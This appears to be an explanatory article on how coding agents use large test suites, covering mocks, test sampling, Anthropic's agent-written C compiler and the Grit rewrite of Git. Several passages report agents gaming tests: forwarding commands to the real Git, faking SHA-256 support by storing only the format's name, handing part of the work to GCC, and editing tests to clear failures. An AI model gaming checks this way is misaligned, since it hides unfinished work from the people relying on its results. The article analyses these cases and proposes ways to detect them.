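# Coding agents and large test suites: where they get stuck, and how fast mocked test kits shorten the cycle

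## How a coding agent uses a test suite, and what makes the cycle slow

A coding agent is a large language model that can read and edit files and run commands, repeatedly and without a person approving each step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Coding agents are often asked to make a test suite pass. A test suite is a collection of short programs that each run part of a piece of software and compare the result with the right answer. Many projects and standards bodies maintain an official suite and treat its result as the final judgement on whether the software works.

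In each cycle, the agent edits the code, runs the tests and reads the failures before editing again. If the suite finishes in seconds, the agent can complete many cycles in a working day, but some official suites take hours, which leaves time for only a few. To shorten the cycle, engineers can spread the tests over many machines, run only a sample of them, or replace the slow parts of the test set-up with fast imitations. How much each of these helps depends on which parts of the cycle take the most time.

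### One cycle, step by step

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, instructions and memory, runs the commands the model outputs, and determines when the model runs again. Many papers call this layer the "agent harness", which is different from a test harness, the program that runs tests and reports the results.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete example of Qwen Code, an open-source agent, fixing a failing test. The agent runs pytest, a common Python test harness, to confirm the failure. It then opens the relevant source files, looks for the bug, changes the code and runs pytest again, continuing until every test passes.

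In languages such as C or Rust, a compiler must turn the edited source text into a program before the tests can run. This build is also a check, since code that doesn't compile can't pass any tests. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, describes a sequence that starts with lightweight checks by compilers, type checkers and linters (programs that flag suspicious code without running it). Running the program then exposes crashes and timeouts, and the tests show whether its behaviour matches the specification.

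The scaffold adds the test output to the conversation and resends the whole conversation to the model every turn, so a long log keeps taking up space after the agent has dealt with the failure. After a failed check, the agent may diagnose the fault, fetch a file it had not read, rewrite a small part of the code, hand the problem to another agent or abandon the attempt. Fu and colleagues argue that the loop should stop on evidence, such as the required checks passing or further attempts no longer improving the result, rather than on the model's own confidence. A model has no internal clock, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *AgentTime*, so the length of the wait does not by itself affect these decisions.

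Agents run tests many times even on small tasks. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, ranging from 2.0 to 18.7 depending on the model and the scaffold. Much of this is repetition. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude Code on similar tasks with two small models. The agent issued the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of the tasks with one model and 97% with the other, and the longest streak was 56.

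### Kinds of test

Bender's chapter *Testing Overview* in the 2020 book *Software Engineering at Google* sorts tests by scope, meaning how much code a test is meant to check. The first three kinds below follow that scheme.

- A **unit test** checks one small piece of code: the subtraction function, given 2 and 5, returns −3.
- An **integration test** checks a few components together: the server saves a customer's address and reads the same address back from its database.
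- An **end-to-end test** checks the whole system: a script opens a browser, books a flight and looks for the confirmation page.
- A **conformance test** checks an implementation against a published standard: a program that reads XML, a common file format, must reject a file in which a tag never closes.

A conformance test takes its expected results from a standard, and it can be of any scope. NIST, the US standards institute, says conformance can't be tested unless the standard sets out its requirements. A Simon Fraser University page gives the XML Conformance Test Suite as an example. Unlike an ordinary suite, which serves one product, it serves a standard that many different programs have to share.

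Google classifies tests by size as well as scope, because scope alone doesn't determine how long a test takes. Size depends on the resources a test may use. A small test runs inside a single process and may not touch the network or the disk. A medium test may start several processes on one machine, such as a database, and a large test may span many machines. Speed depends mostly on size. Bender notes that a test can cover everything a server does with a request and still be small, if imitations replace the database and the file system. Mocks therefore reduce the resources a test needs while preserving most of what it checks.

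### Kinds of imitation

In the broad sense, which is the useful one here, a mock is any imitation of a component that responds quickly and predictably in tests. "Mocking" also refers to a narrower technique, checking how the code called a function. For that reason, in *Test Doubles*, another chapter of the Google book, Trenk and Bly avoid the word for the general practice.

The simplest test double is a stub, which returns answers that the programmer fixed in advance. A stub for a credit card service might approve every charge, which lets a shop's software reach the next step without a bank but is no good for testing refunds. A fake is a simple working version of the real thing. The standard example is an in-memory database, which stores and retrieves records like a real one but keeps them in the test program's memory and loses them when the program ends. A fake takes more work to write than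 a stub, and someone has to keep its behaviour in line with the original.

In recorded replay, as Google described it in a 2023 account of its test environments, engineers run the system once against its real dependencies, save the responses, and play them back in later runs. The recordings go stale, so engineers have to decide how often to make new ones, and anything containing a date or a random number may fail to match. A simulator computes how a system would behave. For example, autopilot software can run against a program that calculates the aircraft's motion from moment to moment, including in situations that nobody has recorded.

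A mocked test kit combines such imitations with a test harness and a set of test cases, so that an agent gets results in seconds instead of waiting far longer for the official suite. The term has no settled definition. The danger is a false pass, where code works with the imitation but fails with the real component.

Trenk and Bly prefer the real component wherever it is fast and predictable enough, but they give no fixed limit for "fast enough". They write that an extra second per test may be acceptable with five tests but not with 500. The total added time is the extra time per test multiplied by the number of tests, so it grows with the suite.

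### The time one run takes

A simple formula gives the time T of one run of the suite:

**T = S + N · t / w**

S is the set-up time before the first test starts, such as the time to build the program and start a database. N is the number of tests, t is the average time per test, and w is the number of workers (processes or machines that run tests at the same time).

T is close to a best case, because the formula assumes that the tests are independent and that the work spreads evenly over the workers. Graves notes in *Larger Testing*, also from the Google book, that larger tests often lack isolation and can interfere with one another, for example when two of them change the same record. A run also can't end before its longest test does, so a single ten-minute test makes the run take at least ten minutes, however many workers there are. Set-up can grow with w too, if every worker needs its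 own database.

A hypothetical suite of 10,000 tests, averaging half a second each, would take 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes, on one worker. Sixteen workers would finish the tests in about 312 seconds, and 60 seconds of set-up would bring the total to 6.2 minutes. If mocks then cut the average test from 0.5 to 0.02 seconds, the tests would take only 12.5 seconds and the whole run 1.2 minutes, most of it set-up.

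The agent also needs time to read the output and write the next change. Suppose the model takes five minutes per cycle.

| Test set-up | One run | One full cycle | Cycles in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, real components | 83 min | 88 min | about 5 |
| 16 workers, real components | 6.2 min | 11.2 min | about 43 |
| 16 workers, mocks | 1.2 min | 6.2 min | about 77 |

The parallel workers multiply the number of cycles by eight, while the mocks multiply it by only 1.8 even though they make every test 25 times faster. In the last row, the model accounts for 300 of the cycle's 372 seconds and set-up for 60. Cutting test time to zero would raise the count only from 77 to 80, whereas removing set-up would raise it to 92. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part still takes.

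The gain from mocks looks small here partly because they were added after the extra workers. With a single worker and the same minute of set-up, mocks allow about 51 cycles, which is more than the real components allow with 16 workers. Adding the workers after the mocks then brings the smaller gain. A team with one machine and a slow database should probably start with the mocks.

A 25-fold gain per test has precedent. In O'Reilly's *Test Double*, a chapter of *xUnit Test Patterns* (2007), Gerard Meszaros describes a project whose tests ran 50 times faster after in-memory tables replaced a database. That is one project, and tests that spend their time computing would gain much less. Bender warns that running tests in parallel eventually fails to keep up as the number of slow tests grows, and describes how tests become slow. A test may begin with one dependency that takes five seconds to respond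 and, after years of growth, wait on a dozen services for five minutes. A programmer can also slow many tests by putting a half-second wait into a widely used helper function.

### Where agents' time goes in practice

The five minutes of model time are the most doubtful number in the example. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. For each request, meaning everything the agent does in response to one user message, the agent spent an average of 1.7 minutes generating text and 2.5 minutes running tools. One request can contain several test cycles, so five minutes for one cycle looks high, at least for everyday work. With 1.7 minutes of model time per cycle, the three rows of the table would give about 6, 61 and 165 cycles, and the mocks would multiply the count by 2.7. When the model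 is faster, slow tests take up a larger share of each cycle.

In the data of Zhu and colleagues, calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of tool time. Some of those calls were waits for a second agent or for an answer from the user, so the share due to tests is smaller. Zheng and colleagues measured tests separately and found that running them took 73% of the time spent on shell commands with one model and 45% with the other. Starting the agent and its container (the isolated environment in which it works) also took 31–48% of each task's total time. This startup happens once per task, not once per cycle, but it is a large part of a job that lasts five to eleven minutes.

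Some direct evidence that agents benefit from shorter waits comes from builds rather than test suites. *CodeReel* (2026) is a system for agents that write code to produce videos, and it reuses finished frames where it can instead of rendering the whole video again. In 14 pairs of Claude Code sessions, on topics not used in developing the system, the median wait per build fell by 38% and total waiting time fell by 31%. Sessions also ended sooner, and the final videos matched a full render exactly.

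More test cycles help only if the agent learns something from them, and on small bugs it may not. Lin and colleagues gave three agents 200 SWE-bench bugs, once letting them run tests freely and once telling them not to run any. For the two commercial agents, the share of bugs solved differed by 1.25 percentage points between the two conditions, which is within chance, and Claude Code finished in about half the time without tests. When the researchers blocked Claude Code's test commands on 100 of the bugs, it solved 63, compared with 67 when it could run tests freely.

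Those were mostly bugs that a model can fix by reading, and the commercial agents needed only one edit in 54–66% of cases. That is unlikely to hold for a job with thousands of separate behaviours to get right. The study also found that in 81–100% of the commercial agents' failures, the code passed the agent's own test runs but then failed the official evaluation. This finding probably does apply to large jobs, and a faster cycle doesn't help when the agent's tests disagree with the official evaluation.

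### Inner, middle and outer loops

*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the shortcomings of coding benchmarks, sorts the feedback an agent can get by scope, delay and reliability. Inner-loop signals, such as compiler errors, type errors and tests, arrive within seconds or minutes. They are easy to get but cover little of the work. Middle-loop signals, such as simulations and reviewers' requests, take minutes to hours and cover more. Outer-loop signals take days or weeks and include whether maintainers accept the change, whether someone later reverts it and whether customers report faults. These are the most accurate, but it is often hard to trace them to a single change.

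The paper lists tests under the inner loop without separating fast ones from slow ones. By its own time limits, the 83-minute run in the example belongs to the middle loop, as does any official suite that takes hours. Unit tests and the 1.2-minute mocked run belong to the inner loop, and the 6.2-minute parallel run barely fits there. Mocking therefore moves a check from the middle loop to the inner one, but the check no longer covers the components that the mocks replace.

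Gorinova and colleagues also distinguish signals that the agent's side can change from signals that it can't. Tests in the agent's own workspace are the first kind, since an agent can make a failure disappear by editing the test. An official suite that the agent has no permission to alter is the second kind, which is a reason to keep using it even when a faster kit exists.

They also recommend using the slow signals to find out which fast ones are reliable, and an official suite can be used to check a mocked kit in the same way. In the example, an agent that runs the mocked tests on nine cycles out of ten and the real ones on the tenth still completes about 72 cycles in eight hours, instead of 77.

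## Anthropic's C compiler: sampled tests and a reference compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 coding agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. Carlini wanted the compiler to be written in Rust, use no outside components, accept the same options as GCC (the standard free C compiler), and be able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

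The agents all ran Claude Opus 4.6. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. An average session therefore cost about $10 and, if all 16 agents ran around the clock, lasted about 2.7 hours. Carlini specified a few points of the design but wrote none of the compiler, and put most of the effort into the tests and the feedback the agents got from them.

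### The loop, the locks and the shared repository

An ordinary Claude Code session eventually stops and waits for a person, so Carlini ran it in an endless loop. A short script starts a session with a fixed prompt, saves the output to a log file, and starts another session when that one finishes. The prompt tells the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its current piece, work out what to do next, and continue until the result is perfect. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by running a command that killed every shell on its machine.

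Sixteen of these loops ran side by side, each in its own container. The agents shared their work through Git, a system that stores every version of a set of files and merges changes from different contributors. A session went like this:

1. The agent copies the shared repository into its container.
2. It claims a task by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder named `current_tasks`. This file is the lock.
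3. If two agents claim the same task, Git accepts the claim that arrives first and refuses the other, so the slower agent has to choose a different task.
4. The agent does the work, fetches the other agents' changes and merges them with its own.
5. It sends the result to the shared repository and deletes the lock.
6. The session ends, and the loop starts a new one in a fresh container.

Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini says the agents could resolve them. No agent directed the others, and they could not message each other. Each usually took the next most obvious problem. Agents started each session with no memory of the last, so Carlini had them keep README files and progress notes up to date. An agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of failed fixes. A few agents had standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or writing documentation. The set-up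 was simple enough for others to copy, and it inspired Grit, a rewrite of Git.

### Test output for an agent that cannot tell time

Carlini wrote the first test harness much as one would for a person, then had to rethink it. An agent has no internal clock, so if left alone it would spend hours running tests instead of making progress. Carlini calls this "time blindness".

Long output caused a different problem, "context window pollution". The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A harness that prints thousands of lines about passing tests fills the window with text the agent doesn't need. The agents read about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote 140 million.

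Carlini changed the harness in several ways:

- It prints a few lines at most and writes everything else to a log file.
- Each error in the log goes on a single line with the word ERROR and the reason, so that an ordinary text search finds both.
- It works out totals in advance, which saves the agent from counting results.
- It reports progress only now and then.
- By default it uses an option called `--fast`, which runs a random sample of 1% or 10% of the tests.

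The last change is the main remedy for time blindness, because an agent that doesn't think about time still gets the short version of the tests.

Carlini's advice is one experienced person's account of what worked, and he gives no before-and-after measurements for any of these changes. Other researchers have run controlled experiments on long logs.

### What a sample covers and what it misses

In the formula for the length of a test run, sampling reduces N, the number of tests, but not S, the set-up time. For the hypothetical suite of 10,000 half-second tests on one worker, with a minute of set-up, the full run takes 84 minutes, a 10% sample takes 9.3 minutes and a 1% sample takes 1.8 minutes. The 1% sample has a tenth as many tests as the 10% sample but runs only five times faster. For Anthropic's compiler, set-up includes building its 100,000 lines of code, so the real gain from the smaller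 sample may have been even lower.

Each agent had its own fixed sample of the tests. At any single moment, the samples together leave out some tests, although Carlini says that the agents still covered all the files between them because their samples differed. If each agent draws a fraction f of the tests independently, a given test is missing from all 16 samples with probability (1 − f)^16. With 10% samples this is 0.185, so the agents cover about 81% of the suite. With 1% samples they cover about 15%.

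Carlini doesn't say whether each new session drew a new sample. If it did, 48 sessions, three per agent, would together cover more than 99% of the tests at a 10% sampling rate. At 1%, reaching that coverage would take about 460 sessions, or roughly three days at the project's pace. If each agent instead kept one sample throughout, the fast option would never run the tests outside those samples. A safer design is to divide the suite into sixteen non-overlapping shares of 6.25%, one per agent. Together the shares cover every test, and each agent runs fewer tests than it would with a random 10%.

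Coverage matters less for a bug that breaks many tests, since the sample needs to contain only one of them. Suppose that a bug breaks m tests. Each is absent from a sample with probability 1 − f, so the bug escapes with a probability of about (1 − f)^m. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because a sample doesn't contain the same test twice. For a bug that breaks 10 tests out of 1,000, it is 34.7% instead of 34.9% with a 10% sample.)

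| Tests the bug breaks | Escapes one 10% sample | Escapes one 1% sample | Escapes all sixteen 10% samples | Escapes all sixteen 1% samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 19% | 85% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | under 0.01% | 20% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | under 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A 10% sample usually catches a change that breaks a whole feature but often misses one that breaks a single odd case. Another agent's sample may catch the odd case later, after the agent that caused it has moved on. An agent that has no context on the change then has to find the cause.

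This probably mattered most near the end. Once the compiler passed 99% of its tests, new features began to break existing ones frequently. Carlini doesn't blame the sampling, but late regressions (things that worked before a change and fail after it) are often narrow, and a sample is likely to miss narrow failures. Carlini responded by adding a continuous integration pipeline, which checks each new change automatically, with stricter rules to keep changes that broke existing code out of the shared repository.

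The sample has to stay fixed for an agent to recognise its own regressions. When 99% of the tests in the 10,000-test suite pass, a random 10% sample contains 10 failures on average, but the number varies by about three from one draw to the next. If the harness drew a new sample for every run, an agent could see 10 failures before an edit and 13 after it even though the edit had broken nothing. If the edit did break a test, the agent would see it change from pass to fail only if both samples included it, which has a one in a hundred chance. With a fixed sample and deterministic tests, any change from pass to fail must come from the agent's edit or from code it has just merged. However, the agent's quick runs then always miss the same 90% of the suite, so it helps to give other agents different samples.

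### Why sixteen agents stalled on the Linux kernel

While many tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could take a different failing test. After the pass rate reached 99%, each agent tried to compile a different small real-world project, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua.

Once the agents started compiling the Linux kernel, sixteen of them made no more progress than one would have. Compiling the kernel produces a single pass-or-fail result instead of hundreds of independent ones, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the other agents' fixes.

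Carlini solved the problem by using GCC as an oracle, a trusted source of the right answer. A new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed down which files could be at fault.

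The search is quick because each trial can rule out half of the remaining suspect files. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an outside test of the compiler, used a standard configuration of Linux 6.9 with 2,844 C files. If the agents' compiler handles a tenth of those files and gets exactly one wrong, at most nine more trials will find it. Compiling the whole kernel with GCC took 73 minutes on the tester's six-core virtual machine, but a harness can keep the files GCC has already compiled. Each later trial then only involves swapping the suspect files, linking the kernel and booting it. Carlini doesn't report how long each trial took.

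Random selection also gave the agents different bugs to work on. Suppose the new compiler miscompiles 50 of the 2,844 files. A kernel built entirely with it contains all 50 faulty files, and every agent runs into the same fault first. A random 2% of the files contains one faulty file on average. About 36% of samples contain none, and 37% contain exactly one, so an agent can isolate and fix that fault without interfering with the others' work.

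This is close to the reverse of a mock. A trusted component replaced most of the new code, so a failure pointed to the small part that remained. The test used no imitations, which removes one source of false passes. But the method needs an existing program that does the same job and can be mixed with the new one file by file, and few projects have one.

It also misses faults that need two files. After the file-by-file search, some pairs of files still failed together even though each file worked separately. Carlini doesn't explain why, but one possible cause is that the functions in each file use more memory than GCC's versions would, and the kernel runs out only when one calls the other. A random tenth of the files contains any particular pair only about 1% of the time, and 2,844 files make about four million pairs, too many to try in turn. Carlini used delta debugging, which removes parts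 of a failing case as long as the failure remains, until it finds a smallest set that still fails.

Mixing compilers can also expose faults that stay hidden when one compiler builds everything. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a small operating system for which a Claude agent also wrote the compiler. That compiler miscalculated positions in arrays, but nobody noticed at first because the code that wrote the arrays and the code that read them made the same mistake. The bug appeared only when a program read an array that the Linux kernel had written. A kernel compiled mostly with GCC should reveal this kind of error quickly, since the files GCC compiles calculate the positions correctly.

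### Results and limits

Carlini reports that the finished compiler can build a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles SQLite, PostgreSQL, Redis, FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture test" suite. An earlier attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real project, so passing the suites is a poor guide to whether a compiler can build one.

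The compiler failed most clearly on the code that starts a PC. An x86 processor starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs there. The agents' compiler could produce correct 16-bit code, but the result was over 60 kilobytes. The compiler therefore calls GCC, the same program used to check the agents' work, for that part. Carlini describes this as cheating. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), Desai, Hu and colleagues treat handing work to a forbidden reference program as a shortcut that a benchmark has to block.

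The compiler also lacked a dependable assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, and Carlini's demonstration used GCC's. Its code ran slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these shortcomings, but new features and repairs kept breaking working features. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's ability.

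The later README in Anthropic's published repository, *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, goes further, claiming that the compiler has its own assembler and linker and that the PostgreSQL it builds passes all 237 of that project's regression tests. Its only human-written paragraph advises against using the code because nobody has validated it, and warns that the rest of the documentation may be false.

### What outside testers found

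The example program in the README, which prints a greeting, failed to compile on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux because the compiler looked for two standard files in the wrong places. The agents' containers probably had those files where the compiler expected them. If so, tests run there could not have revealed the fault.

The kernel test in *CCC vs GCC* also failed. The compiler compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but linking them produced 40,784 errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini, because the tester appears to have used the compiler's own assembler for the C files, while Carlini's demonstration used GCC's.

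Random testing gave a better measure of correctness. John Regehr (2026) reported results from Csmith and YARPGen, two programs created by his research group that write random C code to test compilers. YARPGen works out in advance what each of its programs should print. Csmith can't do that, so testers compile its programs with two compilers and compare the outputs, again using an existing compiler as the oracle. In an early trial, the new compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. These are high rates for a compiler that passes 99% of most suites. Random programs mix many language features in ways nobody planned, which may explain much of the gap.

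Regehr then tested the compiler with YARPGen, cut each failing program down to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's Codex so that Codex could fix the compiler bug. After 11 fixes, the compiler produced no wrong code for about 200,000 new YARPGen programs or for about 200,000 Csmith programs. With no failures in 200,000 trials, the true failure rate for programs from each generator is very likely below one in 67,000.

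The Csmith result is more informative because Regehr had not used Csmith to find the bugs. It bears on a criticism in *The Claude C Compiler* by Chris Lattner (2026), a longtime compiler developer. Lattner found design choices that seemed meant to pass tests, where a person would have built something more general, and expected the compiler to do badly outside its test suite. The early failure rates support that. But 11 small repairs should not have been enough for two different generators if the design had fitted only its own tests. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler would be beyond repair in this way. However, both tools cover only part of C, and Regehr expects more basic bugs outside that part.

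Both of these tools also generate only valid programs. In *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, a developer gave the two compilers six deliberately broken programs. GCC reported a problem with all six, while the new compiler accepted four without reporting anything, including one that stored text in an integer variable. The layout of the repository's integration tests suggests a reason. Each test consists of a program, its expected output and its exit code, with no place to record that the program should fail to compile. A conformance suite normally includes inputs that must be rejected, such as an XML file with an unclosed tag.

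Speed was a weakness almost everywhere, but a single query inflates the most dramatic figure. In *CCC vs GCC*, a set of SQLite queries took 10.3 seconds when SQLite was compiled by GCC without optimisation and 2 hours 6 minutes when it was compiled by the new compiler, 737 times as long. One query accounts for about 98% of the longer time, and without it the ratio is roughly 12. The tester attributes the slow query to inefficient code repeated a billion times, but the inefficiencies listed would explain a slowdown of perhaps tenfold, and this query was 158,000 times slower. GCC's version also finished it in 0.047 seconds, far too fast for a billion steps. A compiler bug probably made SQLite do far more work to reach the same correct answer, which a test that checks only the answer would miss.

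Other programs did better. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, tested the compiler on the eight C programs in a standard processor benchmark. Performance fell by more than 70% on average compared with GCC, and one program crashed consistently on an ARM processor. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran found that a small simulator compiled with Claude's compiler ran 12% faster than with unoptimised GCC, but 2.76 times slower than with GCC's usual optimisations. Carlini's statement about slow code therefore holds for most, but not all, of the programs people tried.

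### Agent-built compilers since then

*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) describes another C compiler in Rust, which agents using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash built in 123 hours for $44.38 in model fees. That is about 1/450 of what Carlini spent, but this compiler targets only x86 processors, and the checks did not include the Linux kernel.

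Their agents got tasks from a parent agent instead of choosing their own, and the parent reviewed each change against the tests before accepting it. As the compiler grew, the researchers also repeatedly tested it on the same 100 Csmith programs. At first 61 passed, and after repairs 93 did. The other seven timed out, as they also did under an established compiler. A later version still passed the same 93, so the researchers could tell that later changes hadn't undone those repairs. But the agents had made the repairs in response to these programs, so the score is a less reliable guide to performance on new programs than Regehr's Csmith run.

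Writing a C compiler in Rust is also one of the 20 tasks in SWE-Marathon, which compares the result with GCC's on 896 tests. The benchmark gives agents some tests to use while they work and keeps stricter ones for grading. In results Desai and colleagues published in June 2026, every agent succeeded in fewer than 30% of its attempts across the 20 tasks, which had time limits of two to ten hours. Agents often failed because they checked their own work poorly.

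Monperrus went through the full record of the TinyMonOS project to see how such faults come to light. Of 113 defects in the system, 45 produced no error message, only wrong output, a hang or damaged data. The agent had written unit tests for its assembler, but none of them used one instruction for storing large numbers. The assembler got that instruction wrong, and only the test that booted the whole system caught the mistake, because the program that starts the machine used the instruction.

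## Grit: rewriting Git against 42,000 tests

Git, which Carlini's agents used to share their work, has an official suite of more than 42,000 tests in over 1,400 scripts. In June 2026, Scott Chacon's *Grit* described how coding agents rewrote Git in Rust and got 41,715 of 42,001 tests (99.3%) to pass. Chacon, who co-founded GitHub and GitButler, a company that makes Git tools, got the idea from Anthropic's C compiler experiment.

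Git consists of many small commands that call one another, so a program that needs part of Git usually has to start it as a separate process. Chacon wanted a library that other programs could include directly. The agents wrote a library of about 100,000 lines and a command-line program of about 260,000 lines that imitates Git closely enough to run the official tests.

Most of the work took place in early April and early June. Chacon estimates that it cost $10,000 to $15,000 and used about 45 billion tokens, or about 30 cents and a million tokens per passing test. These figures are rough because the records also include other projects. Carlini's agents cost more but used only about 2 billion tokens. Chacon paid less per token partly by using a cheaper model and flat-rate subscriptions, and the two totals may also differ in how they count text that a model rereads.

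### What the 99.3% includes

Chacon marked some parts of the suite as skipped because they didn't seem worth recreating in a library, including the email features, translated messages, importers for the older version-control systems Perforce and Subversion, and some of the indexes that speed up work in large repositories. He says Grit passes the tests for everything that nearly any reader would need.

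Neither Chacon nor the README of GitButler's *Grit* explains how the skipped tests affect the count. An earlier README, reproduced in The Ruby Toolbox's *schacon grit*, says the progress figures come from a table of test files and a script in the project's repository, but gives no rule for counting skipped tests.

The rule for counting skipped tests could affect the pass rate. Git's tests report results in a plain text format called TAP, in which the line for a passing test starts with "ok" and the line for a failing test with "not ok". A skipped test also gets an "ok" line, with a note about the skip, so a script that counted every "ok" line would count skipped tests as passes. If that happened with 1,000 tests, the real pass rate would be about 97%. A test script that skips everything from the start reports no individual tests, so its tests drop out of both the pass count and the total.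 If the count instead treats skipped tests as not passed, they could account for many of the 286 missing passes.

Some of the 286 may also be tests that the original Git fails. Git's test manual describes a way to mark tests that demonstrate known faults. Running the original Git through Chacon's harness would give the highest score Grit could reasonably be expected to reach.

Whatever the exact share, the score doesn't show that Grit is ready to use. Chacon warns that Grit may corrupt data. In the README, GitButler says it has "not been used for realsies" and is probably very slow, or completely broken in places the suite doesn't check.

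### Handing commands to the real Git

An agent that has to make Git's tests pass can take a shortcut by writing a function that forwards each command to the real Git on the same machine and returns the result. Early code in Grit did this. A couple of times, Chacon saw far too many tests pass far too quickly, realised why, and then tightened the agents' instruction file to forbid the shortcut.

More tests would not have exposed this shortcut. A program that passed every command through to the real Git could do as well as Git on any suite, including held-out tests. A person can find the shortcut by reading the code, or by removing the real Git and rerunning the tests.

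Git's own test harness normally starts Git through small wrapper scripts that keep the tests from using files from a Git already installed on the machine. This helps when a new build lacks a command and would otherwise use the installed version by accident, but it would not stop a program that calls the installed Git by its full path. A stricter set-up would run the tests in a container with no other Git, or replace the installed Git with a stub that records every call and returns an error.

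The same problem can happen by accident with a suite option that lets developers test an installed copy of Git instead of the one they have just built. According to the manual, if the installed copy is incomplete, the suite silently tests parts of the built version instead. If a team used this option to test an unfinished rewrite, some of the passes could come from the original Git.

### SHA-256 support in name only

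Git identifies everything it stores by a hash, a fixed-length string computed from the contents. For most of its history it has used SHA-1, a hash function that is no longer secure, and its developers are moving to the newer SHA-256. *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more* (Corbet, 2025) lists this change among the main topics on the way to Git 3.0, so anyone rewriting Git can't treat it as a minor feature.

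Grit passed the tests that create SHA-256 repositories, but Chacon found that it didn't work at all in one. When he asked Claude why, it answered that only a handful of tests create such a repository, and they check only that Git then reports the format as SHA-256. None adds a file, makes a commit or lists the history. Grit stored the format's name in the repository's configuration and reported it correctly, but still computed SHA-1 hashes.

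This diagnosis came from an agent, but it cites the lines of the tests and fits the failure Chacon had already seen. The shortcut also left out nearly all the work. Git's documentation shows the configuration value as a single line, `objectFormat = sha256`, but the same design requires Git to convert stored objects between the two formats and keep a table matching their old and new names.

The example shows why a test suite only samples a specification. A full specification of Git would cover every command in every kind of repository. Grit has more than 140 commands, and a repository can use either of two hash functions and either of two ways of storing branch names. That makes more than 560 combinations, before counting the commands' options. No suite checks them all, so people who read the results fill the gaps with assumptions. For example, if saving a version works with SHA-1 and Git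 accepts the SHA-256 setting, they assume that saving works with SHA-256 too.

That assumption is fairly safe for the original Git, because its developers meant to support the format and wrote the tests to protect code they had already written. An agent that writes code to pass the tests has no such intention, so it may leave the cases the tests don't cover unimplemented.

Git's developers test SHA-256 by running the same tests again with a different value for `GIT_TEST_DEFAULT_HASH`, the variable that sets which hash function the test scripts use. In 2020 the Git developer brian m. carlson proposed running the suite first with SHA-1 and then with SHA-256 in one of the project's automated checks. The script behind those checks, Git's *run build and tests*, now has a separate job for SHA-256.

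Under that setting, thousands of ordinary tests would have tried to store files in SHA-256 repositories, making Grit's missing support obvious. The official suite could therefore have caught the fault, but not in the mode that produced the 99.3%. A second full run takes about as long as the first, but a small sample would have been enough here, since a gap this large should break tests in most scripts.

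Even together, the two runs are only a sample, because the manual lists more than 20 other settings that run the whole suite through less common parts of the code. The suite also mostly checks correctness rather than speed, which probably explains how Grit could pass it while being, in Chacon's words, "pretty slow".

### The broken test harness

Chacon started on April 1. In mid-April the share of passing tests dropped sharply because one of several parallel agents had broken a fundamental part of the test harness. To Chacon it looked like a massive regression in Grit itself. Chacon began to think that so much parallel work did more harm than good and that the project might cost too much to finish, and almost entirely gave it up.

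In early June, Chacon came back to the code, hoping to save some of it for a simpler purpose. During that work, one of the agents found the mistake and fixed the harness. The pass rate rose back to around 80%, or about 33,600 tests, which persuaded Chacon to finish the project. Most of the code that passed those tests had probably existed since April. The remaining 8,000 or so tests took about another week.

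A simple check would have revealed the problem on the first day. Chacon could have run the harness on the original Git, which should pass nearly everything. If the original suddenly fails too, the new code can't be to blame. Comparing the two results narrows down the cause:

| Original Git | The rewrite | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Still passes | Pass rate falls | A regression in the rewrite |
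| Pass rate falls | Pass rate falls | A fault in the harness or the machine |
| Pass rate falls | Still passes | Someone has changed the tests to fit the rewrite |

The last row matters when agents can edit the tests. Grit's agents also ported tests from Git's suite, according to the earlier README on The Ruby Toolbox. An agent can port a test incorrectly or change the expected answer to match its own code. If the original Git fails the ported test but passes the official version, the port is wrong.

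This check needs to run often, but it can be short. If a fault in the harness breaks a fifth of the scripts, a random sample of 20 will include at least one broken script about 99% of the time. The five simple scripts in the manual's example take between 0.04 and 0.5 seconds each. Many others take longer, but 20 should still be quick enough to run after every change to the harness and at least once a day. The original Git's results should stay the same from run to run, so a team can save them and look only for differences.

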